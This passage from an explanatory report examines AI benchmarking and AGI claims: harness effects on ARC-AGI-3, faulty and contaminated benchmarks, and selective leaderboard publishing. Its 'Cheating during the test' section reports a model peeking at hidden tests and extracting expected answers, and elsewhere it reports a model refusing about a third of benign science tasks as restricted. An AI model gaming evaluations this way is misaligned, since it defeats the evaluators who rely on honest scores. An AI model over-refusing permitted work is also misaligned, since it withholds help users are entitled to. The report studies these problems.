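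José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure to grade the questions in his C-Test, which asks test-takers to continue a series of letters. For instance, the series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. He chose series for which one explanation was much simpler than any other, which also made the choice of reference machine matter less. But test-takers only had to look at a pattern and predict what came next, so the C-Test didn't measure how well they would explore or act.

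Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an interactive test for systems of any kind, speed and level of ability. It works roughly like this:

1. The tester generates a very simple environment at random and discards it if the system's actions would make no difference to its rewards.
2. The system interacts with the environment for a very short time. Rewards can be positive or negative, and the designers balance them so that random behaviour earns zero on average.
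3. If the system does well, the next environment is more complex. If it does badly, the next one is simpler.
4. The time allowed also grows from one environment to the next, so that a slow system eventually gets a chance to act.
5. The tester can stop at any point and calculate a score from the rewards and the complexity of the environments. A longer test gives a more reliable score.

The anYnt project's test moves quickly to tasks near the limit of what the subject can do, much as an optician does with the letters a patient can read. The project's page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, gives the ultimate goal as measuring apes, humans and machines on one scale.

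The early trials were discouraging. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including both designers, gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. The people used a specially designed screen. Both had to move around a small set of connected cells in which one character left good rewards and another left bad ones. On average, Q-learning did about as well as the people.

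The researchers concluded from this result that such tests might distinguish between agents of the same kind but didn't place humans and machines correctly on a common scale. In other words, the test lacked measurement invariance. Taken at face value, the result would have meant that a few dozen lines of code had reached human-level intelligence. The researchers suspected that one reason was that much of human intelligence is social, while randomly generated environments hardly ever contain other intelligent agents. People may also have expected the cells to mean something and wasted time looking for a meaning.

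### Astra against the list of proposed tests

Without a universal measure, testers can still see how a system does on tests already proposed. On September 10, 2026, the AGI Society published such a comparison for GPT-6 Astra. It covers methods as different as Atari games, robot scientists and crash statistics for self-driving cars, along with seven older proposals from a survey presented at a 2020 conference. Hardly any of those seven would suit all three greenhouse systems.

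| Proposed test | What the system must do | Which system it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation game (Turing test) | Pass for a person in written conversation | The language-model agent |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers can't explain from its design | The language-model agent and perhaps the robot |
| Psychometric tests | Answer questions written for people | The language-model agent |
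| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve problems with whatever objects are in a room | The robot |
| Wozniak Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | The robot |
| Robot Student Test | Enrol at a university and earn a degree | A robot that can also read and write |
| Nilsson Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Depends on the job |

The Lovelace Test, which a system passes by producing output its developers cannot explain, is a particularly odd common standard. A language model may pass too easily because its developers can rarely trace how it arrived at a given sentence, while a symbolic system that records every step of its reasoning might never pass, however inventive it was.

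The society gives seven scores for Astra itself, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. It identifies an independent tester for only one of the seven, ARC-AGI-3. At least two of the older proposals, the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, have only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. Astra was not directly tested on other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

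An earlier model's test results can overstate or understate how well a newer model would do. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the model had been told to play a particular character. Astra is far more capable than GPT-4.5, but it could do worse at the imitation game if, for example, OpenAI had trained it more firmly to say that it is an AI.

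The comparison also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that, by Marcus's count, Astra manages one or two. Toby Walsh doubts that any single test will ever be enough, and in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, he gives the word "general" as the reason.

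### Does general intelligence need a body?

The coffee test assumes that an AGI can act in the physical world, and Yann LeCun made a similar assumption when he answered Elon Musk with the example of learning to drive. *Levels of AGI* doesn't require physical tasks, and *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers ten cognitive domains and no manual skills, but *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* is stricter and requires acting through a body.

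The best argument against requiring a body is that people don't lose their general intelligence when they become paralysed. A paralysed surgeon can still diagnose patients, teach students and tell a colleague where to cut. On this view a body is equipment, and a system without one may still understand the physical world. There is some evidence that language models do. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models an assembly manual and photos of half-built IKEA furniture and asked them to find the mistakes. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini : lequel repère le mieux les erreurs de montage IKEA ?*, Astra scored 80%, while the best model of November 2025 had scored 28%. The test used only 60 photos of three pieces of furniture, and spotting assembly mistakes is easier than assembling the furniture.

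People on the other side can reply that the surgeon lacks working limbs, while a language model often can't use the working limbs it is given. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs per task. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across all ten tasks. To pick up a wet sock, a person has to perceive its shape, predict how it will sag and correct their grip on the way. If a definition of AGI counts these as cognitive abilities when they help solve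 a puzzle, there seems to be little reason to exclude them when they guide a hand.

But failures like these may come from the robot or its controls rather than the model. The company Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robotic arms, and it succeeded in five attempts out of ten. With better control software and the same model, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. A judge could separate the two explanations by giving a person the same robot, camera and delay between command and movement. If the person couldn't load the washing machine either, the robot or its controls would be the problem, but if she managed it after five practice runs, the model would be missing an ability she has.

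The example of the paralysed surgeon shows that a system can be generally intelligent without having a body of its own. Learning to control one may still matter, since she presumably learned to tie knots and hold a scalpel before she was paralysed. Under a definition limited to cognitive tasks, a claimant can reasonably leave out laundry. Leaving it out makes it much harder to satisfy ARC Prize's definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire.

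## Does a score belong to the model or to the software around it?

Better control software doubled Astra's success with the three bottles, although the model was the same. In 2026, changing the harness also shifted scores by dozens of percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark Greg Brockman cited when he spoke of AGI. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which harness was fair.

### Two settings that tripled a score

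In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*, so its developers suspected a problem with the test. When OpenAI examined the failed games, it traced much of Sol's poor performance to how ARC Prize's harness handled memory.

Before each move, a model like Sol writes private reasoning to try out ideas about the game, then writes a reply containing the move and perhaps a short note. It keeps no memory of its own between moves, so the harness has to send it a record of the game so far, and the model loses anything left out of that record.

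ARC Prize's harness deleted the private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a screen is 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 screens. A game can run to hundreds of screens, and ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one.

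OpenAI changed both settings:

1. **Retained reasoning.** The harness sends the model's private reasoning back to it along with the moves. If Sol works out on move 12 that a switch opens a gate, it can still see that conclusion, and the plan it built on it, on move 13.
2. **Compaction.** When the record gets too long, a summary replaces the older material. The fact about the switch can then survive to move 300, though the summary may leave out other details.

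On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so it is unclear which setting helped more. OpenAI's version also set the memory limit at 175,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) rather than characters. OpenAI considers this a minor difference, because almost every character in the game grids counts as one token.

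ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach for its official scores, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the main point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had run the test through an older type of interface that lacked some features of Anthropic's interface. If it had, the standard approach may have been less neutral than it looked.

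### Astra in both harnesses

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. Its Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July. This table gives Astra's score on the semi-private games and the cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort.

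| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

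Astra did better with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness at the same effort level, and even the most expensive adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.66 times faster.

Here the total cost mostly fell as effort rose, even though more thinking usually costs more money. This is probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves, and every move costs money.

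Reasoning effort changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but only about three in the Provider Adapter, so its effect on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as much with no reasoning effort (the bottom row) as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. The adapter also added more than 60 points with no effort, even though there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Perhaps compaction produced most of that gain, or perhaps "none" doesn't switch reasoning off completely.

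### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't compare

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did too. The comparison is invalid because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so both the model and the harness differ. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol's 7.8% in less than two months.

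The scores that OpenAI and ARC Prize have published fill five of the six places in this table:

| Model and games | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Part of the 92-point gain from 7.8% to 99.9% comes from combining the better model with the better harness, because the harness helps more when the model can make good use of it. The gain therefore has no single correct split between the two. If we change the model first, the better model adds 55 points and the better harness adds 37. But suppose the better harness would also have nearly tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, to about 22%. Changing the harness first would then add only 14 points, and changing the model would add the other 78.

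Even the valid comparison may not be fully equal, because a system allowed to spend more can play for longer. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a post about an earlier model, gives the foundation's testing limit as $10,000, while Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098.

### Is a common harness fair?

The Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. That isn't unreasonable, since a person who knew she would lose her memory every minute would take careful notes. Astra did so, recording objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Sol could take notes too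 but did far worse, so the Standard harness reveals a real difference between the two models.

OpenAI objects that its models are trained to keep their reasoning, and that they do keep it in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. A harness that deletes every model's reasoning puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others. A model trained to put every useful thought into a visible note would lose very little. Two equally able models could then get different scores because only one had been trained to write such notes, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

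The objection is stronger because the volunteers who set ARC Prize's human baseline could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. If the aim is to compare a system with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions that people played under. ARC Prize has argued that an AGI shouldn't need outside software to solve new tasks, but a model's own earlier reasoning hardly seems like outside help.

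OpenAI goes further and recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests that use its production settings. This is more doubtful, because if every developer chose the settings for its own model, the scores would partly measure how much work each had put into its harness. ARC Prize also can't see the hidden reasoning, so it can't inspect what the model carried forward, whereas anyone can read the notes from the Standard harness.

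The Standard harness compares models when each gets the same minimal support, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. A claim of AGI could rest on a score from either, as long as the claimant says which system the claim is about. If it is about Astra as OpenAI offers it to developers, the 99.9% is the relevant score. TNW disagrees, arguing that an assembled system produced the score while the product on sale is a model. But TNW also reports that any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's interface, so customers can buy the assembled system too.

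A model cannot be tested without some software around it, and even a minimal harness involves choices. Before testing Sol, ARC Prize reworded the standard instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. A model tested with the old wording might have scored higher with the new one.

### Scores since September

After the Astra test, ARC Prize promised to report both results for each model and to label them clearly. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores up to November 20, gives only one ARC-AGI-3 figure per release and doesn't name the harness. These are some of its entries:

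| Date in 2026 | Release | ARC-AGI-3 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 9 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| September 2 | OpenAI GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 5.81% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

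The figure for GPT-5.6 is Sol's Standard score, while the figure for GPT-6 matches Astra's result in the Provider Adapter. Anyone who compares the two figures in the column therefore repeats the mistake that TNW corrected.

The three November scores may well come from the Provider Adapter too, since they are so close to its results for Astra. If so, they are little help in judging which of the three models is best, because the benchmark is saturated in that harness. Standard scores would be more useful, since Astra's 62.7% left plenty of room for improvement, but the list doesn't include any for these models.

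The lower scores are even harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% would put it ahead of Astra if both used the Standard harness, but about 27 points behind if both used the Provider Adapter. DeepSeek's 5.81% might reflect a weak model, or it might be partly due to a harness without the memory features that the leaders had.

### Harnesses with tools

Claude Opus 5 has two ARC-AGI-3 scores almost 70 points apart. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16%, while Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for the same model in a harness that Strands Agents makes for software developers.

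Besides preserving memory, that harness writes the current board to a text file and adds it to a log of the whole game. Opus 5 can search the log, write and run its own scripts, check the results, and save a list of moves, which the harness then carries out. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, about 29 per game.

The benchmark's easier public set also has twenty-five games, whereas official scores come from private games. Strands Agents published its code, so outsiders could repeat the run, but it doesn't name anyone who has. Under ARC Prize's rules, which the forum user falcor84 reproduces in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, builders report their own scores on the public games, and ARC Prize verifies them only in extraordinary cases. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort.

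The gap between the two scores doesn't measure the value of the harness, because the games, the tools and the tester all differed, and the reasoning effort may have too. It therefore doesn't support Strands Agents' claim that the gap is intelligence wasted without a harness. The 99.95% score is decent evidence that Opus 5 can beat the public games when it can run code, but not that it matches Astra.

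Letting a model run code also changes the test. ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, the research harness on which Strands Agents based its own. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra deserves credit for writing these tools itself, but the volunteers could not run code and had no scratch pad. The scoring also counts only moves in the game, so a program can try thousands of moves in a simulated copy of the maze and be scored only on the dozen it then makes in the real one. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

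### Equal effort and equal cost

Two models may also run at different effort settings. Anthropic's published results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work in a computer's command line, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 ran at xhigh effort and Astra only at high. The 8.5-point lead may be genuine, but we can't tell how much of it Astra would have made up at xhigh. On ARC-AGI-3, moving from high to xhigh raised Astra's score by 4.5 points in the Standard harness and lowered it by 1.5 in the Provider Adapter.

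Comparing models at settings with the same label would help only a little, because each company defines its own "high" setting, and one company's may use several times as much computation as another's.

Cost is a better common measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost and connects each model's results at different effort levels with a line. A model whose line is above another's at every cost is the better choice for any budget, but if the lines cross, the choice depends on how much the user wants to spend.

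But prices can change without any change in ability. OpenAI cut input and output prices by 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that the cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index fell from $6.24 for the old Astra to $4.00 for the new one. The price cut alone would have lowered it to $4.99. The rest of the drop must come from using fewer tokens or from a steeper discount on text the model has already processed.

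In the same index, the ranking at full effort can mislead a buyer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 57. Sol costs $1.01 per task, about a quarter as much as Astra. For someone with a thousand routine tasks and $1,500 to spend, Sol is the better choice of the two at those settings, but these scores don't show whether Astra would beat it at a lower effort.

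OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra ran at xhigh effort and Fable at its maximum. Running Fable at its maximum favored its score but may have made it look more expensive than necessary, because a cheaper setting might have scored nearly as well. A fairer cost comparison would use the cheapest setting at which each model reaches a given score.

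### Several systems behind one score

Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covers all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

*Fallback* here means that one model hands a task to another. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, declined about 35% of the tasks on the same exam. It classed science questions as cybersecurity or biology, which its safety rules restrict, and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

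The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models twice, once on tasks that it had completed alone and once on tasks to which Opus 4.8 had contributed. Leaving out the shared tasks measures Fable 5 by itself, but it also removes many of the science questions, which can change a model's average a lot. Including them measures the two models together, which is at least what a customer would get.

Only nine tasks are missing, so the effect on OpenAI's comparison is limited. The simplest remedy would be to score Astra on the same 113 tasks. If Astra averaged around 60% on the full exam, dropping the nine could lower its average by at most about three points, and only if it had earned full marks on all nine. Even then, Astra would still lead Fable 5.2, by a smaller margin.

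Notes can also combine the abilities of different models. Agno, which makes software for agents, reports that Google's small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 by itself and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6, while writing only a third as much text per game. A company could save money this way by having an expensive model learn a job once and write notes for cheaper models. But ranking Gemini 3.7 Flash by the higher score would be a mistake, because ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game, and GPT-5.6 had already done much of the learning.

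OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from an internal model, not from Astra. Someone who lists that proof and Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as achievements of "OpenAI's AI" makes the same mistake, even without a shared score, because the results came from at least two systems. Astra's score doesn't show how the internal model would do in unfamiliar games.

A group of systems could still qualify as AGI, at least under OpenAI's charter, but the claimant would have to name the members and test them together. The test would have to include choosing which system handles each task, because if a researcher makes that choice, the researcher supplies part of the group's general intelligence.

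## When can a published score be relied on?

Two models' scores can mislead even when both take the same test in the same harness, at the same effort and cost. The answer key may be wrong, or one model may have seen the answers in training or found them during the test. The comparison also depends on which scores someone chose to publish.

### Faulty tasks

Developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard test of programming for about a year and a half. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 older problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500.

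Many faults survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests were too strict. One requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests covered work that nobody had asked for, such as fixing two extra bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

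The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI checked, which it chose because o3 kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything else and none of those would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was much less room for improvement than there appeared to be. Because OpenAI checked only problems o3 tended to fail, it would also have missed most faults that let a wrong answer pass.

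OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

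That makes the best published score, 80.3%, look strange. If 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, but a model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587, so at least 56 of its passes must have been on broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete repairs, but the agents put only about 30 tasks in that group. The model presumably guessed what some of the other tests required, or had seen the solutions. The engineers' higher counts leave a similar gap.

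*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an outsider's audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This fits fairly well with OpenAI's counts, which fall to about 23% and 25% when tasks that are too easy are excluded.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

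backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. A buyer who only wanted the best model at mathematics had therefore lost little. But a claim of AGI usually depends on reaching a fixed level, and there the errors matter more. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 needed correction or removal. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%.

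### Answers learned in training

The bug reports and repairs behind SWE-bench are public, so they easily end up in training data, which is called contamination. To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct repair and 15 turns to try different questions and hints. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

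All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) had memorised at least some of the material. Given little more than a task's ID number, Gemini produced exact details of the fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task didn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

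This proves that the models had seen some of the answers. It doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but did not estimate the effect on the total score. A model that can't recite an answer may still have learned from it.

Another method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites a significant drop for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. If a model gets 90% on the old questions and 75% on new ones, familiarity with the old questions may explain the 15-point difference, provided the new ones are no harder.

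Developers can reduce the risk of contamination by removing training data that contains a "canary string", a unique run of characters that test authors put in their files. But this doesn't prevent a slower kind of contamination that Bean and colleagues describe. Developers keep the techniques that raise a popular score and drop the others, so their models come to suit the test even if nobody trains on its answers.

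### Cheating during the test

A model can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from a project's record of past changes.

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same harness. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

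| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% (two out of four) if the tester discards the cheating runs. Sol's three values differ for the same reason. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a strong model. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

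Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the usual rule. Someone who wanted to announce AGI could instead cite a model that handles nearly seven weeks of human work.

Of the three ways to score cheating, counting it as failure seems the most sensible, since an employer who asks for a working program doesn't want a forged test result. But the score can be too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, or too high if some cheating went unnoticed. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting values a robust measurement. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

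### Choosing which score to publish

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win about

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 52% for a lead of 11.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the arena shortly before it released Llama 4.

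Every score includes some luck, so the best of many scores tends to be too high. To test this, researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

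LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so there is no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the best score benefits from chance differences too. LMArena's other objections are stronger. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed gains of up to 100 points, but their size depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as new votes come in after release. LMArena also maintained that any developer could test privately, and promised to mark scores as provisional in some cases until 2,000 new votes came in.

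The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's public reply didn't address the most interesting point, that companies could quietly withdraw scores they didn't like. Collecting new votes corrects for luck but doesn't show how the other 26 versions scored. LMArena sees nothing wrong with helping companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the winning version really is better, but it may only be the one whose style the site's voters prefer.

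Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from LMArena. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result may not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, so they also had a stake in the dispute.

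### Who has seen the questions?

Sometimes a company has access to a test before its model is scored on it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI received many of the problems before it announced its record score, and most of the contributing mathematicians had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement from the start.

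Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, one commenter offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to put this in writing. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from owning a test without training on it. For instance, it can use the scores to decide which version of a model to develop further, which its competitors can't do.

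A model that does much better on the problems its developer owns than on the 50 in the holdout set has probably had help. But 50 problems are only enough to detect a large advantage, because a model that can solve 60% of such problems could score anywhere from about 46% to 74% on 50 of them by chance.

Test authors use three main arrangements to control who sees the tasks:

| Task set | Who sees the tasks | Main protection | Main weakness |
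| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone | Outsiders can find faulty tasks and repeat the test | Models may have trained on the answers |
| Semi-private | The tester, and the developer's servers during a test | The tasks aren't on the web for models to learn from | The developer could keep the tasks it receives |
| Fully private | Only the tester | The developer never receives the tasks | Outsiders can't find faulty tasks |

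A semi-private set suits models that run only on their developer's computers, such as GPT-6 Astra, because the tester has to send each task to those computers. Fully private testing requires a copy of the model that the tester can run without the developer. ARC Prize can test competition entries this way, but companies seldom hand over their best models.

The label "private" can mislead, so for any benchmark or evaluator described that way, a reader needs to know who has access to what. Epoch calls nearly all of FrontierMath private, although OpenAI has much of it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts any organisation that hides part of its testing process as a private evaluator, which includes both Chatbot Arena and Scale AI.

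### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A score can be free of all these problems and still be weak evidence of "reasoning" or "intelligence". Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to find out how carefully researchers deal with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. Most of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

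What a score shows also depends on the choice of questions. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good score on it may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its percentages may not apply to the tests behind recent claims of AGI.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't.

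The researchers then tried to predict which questions each model would get right, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. Separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was 0.062 for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, which shows that the method can detect a difference when there is one.

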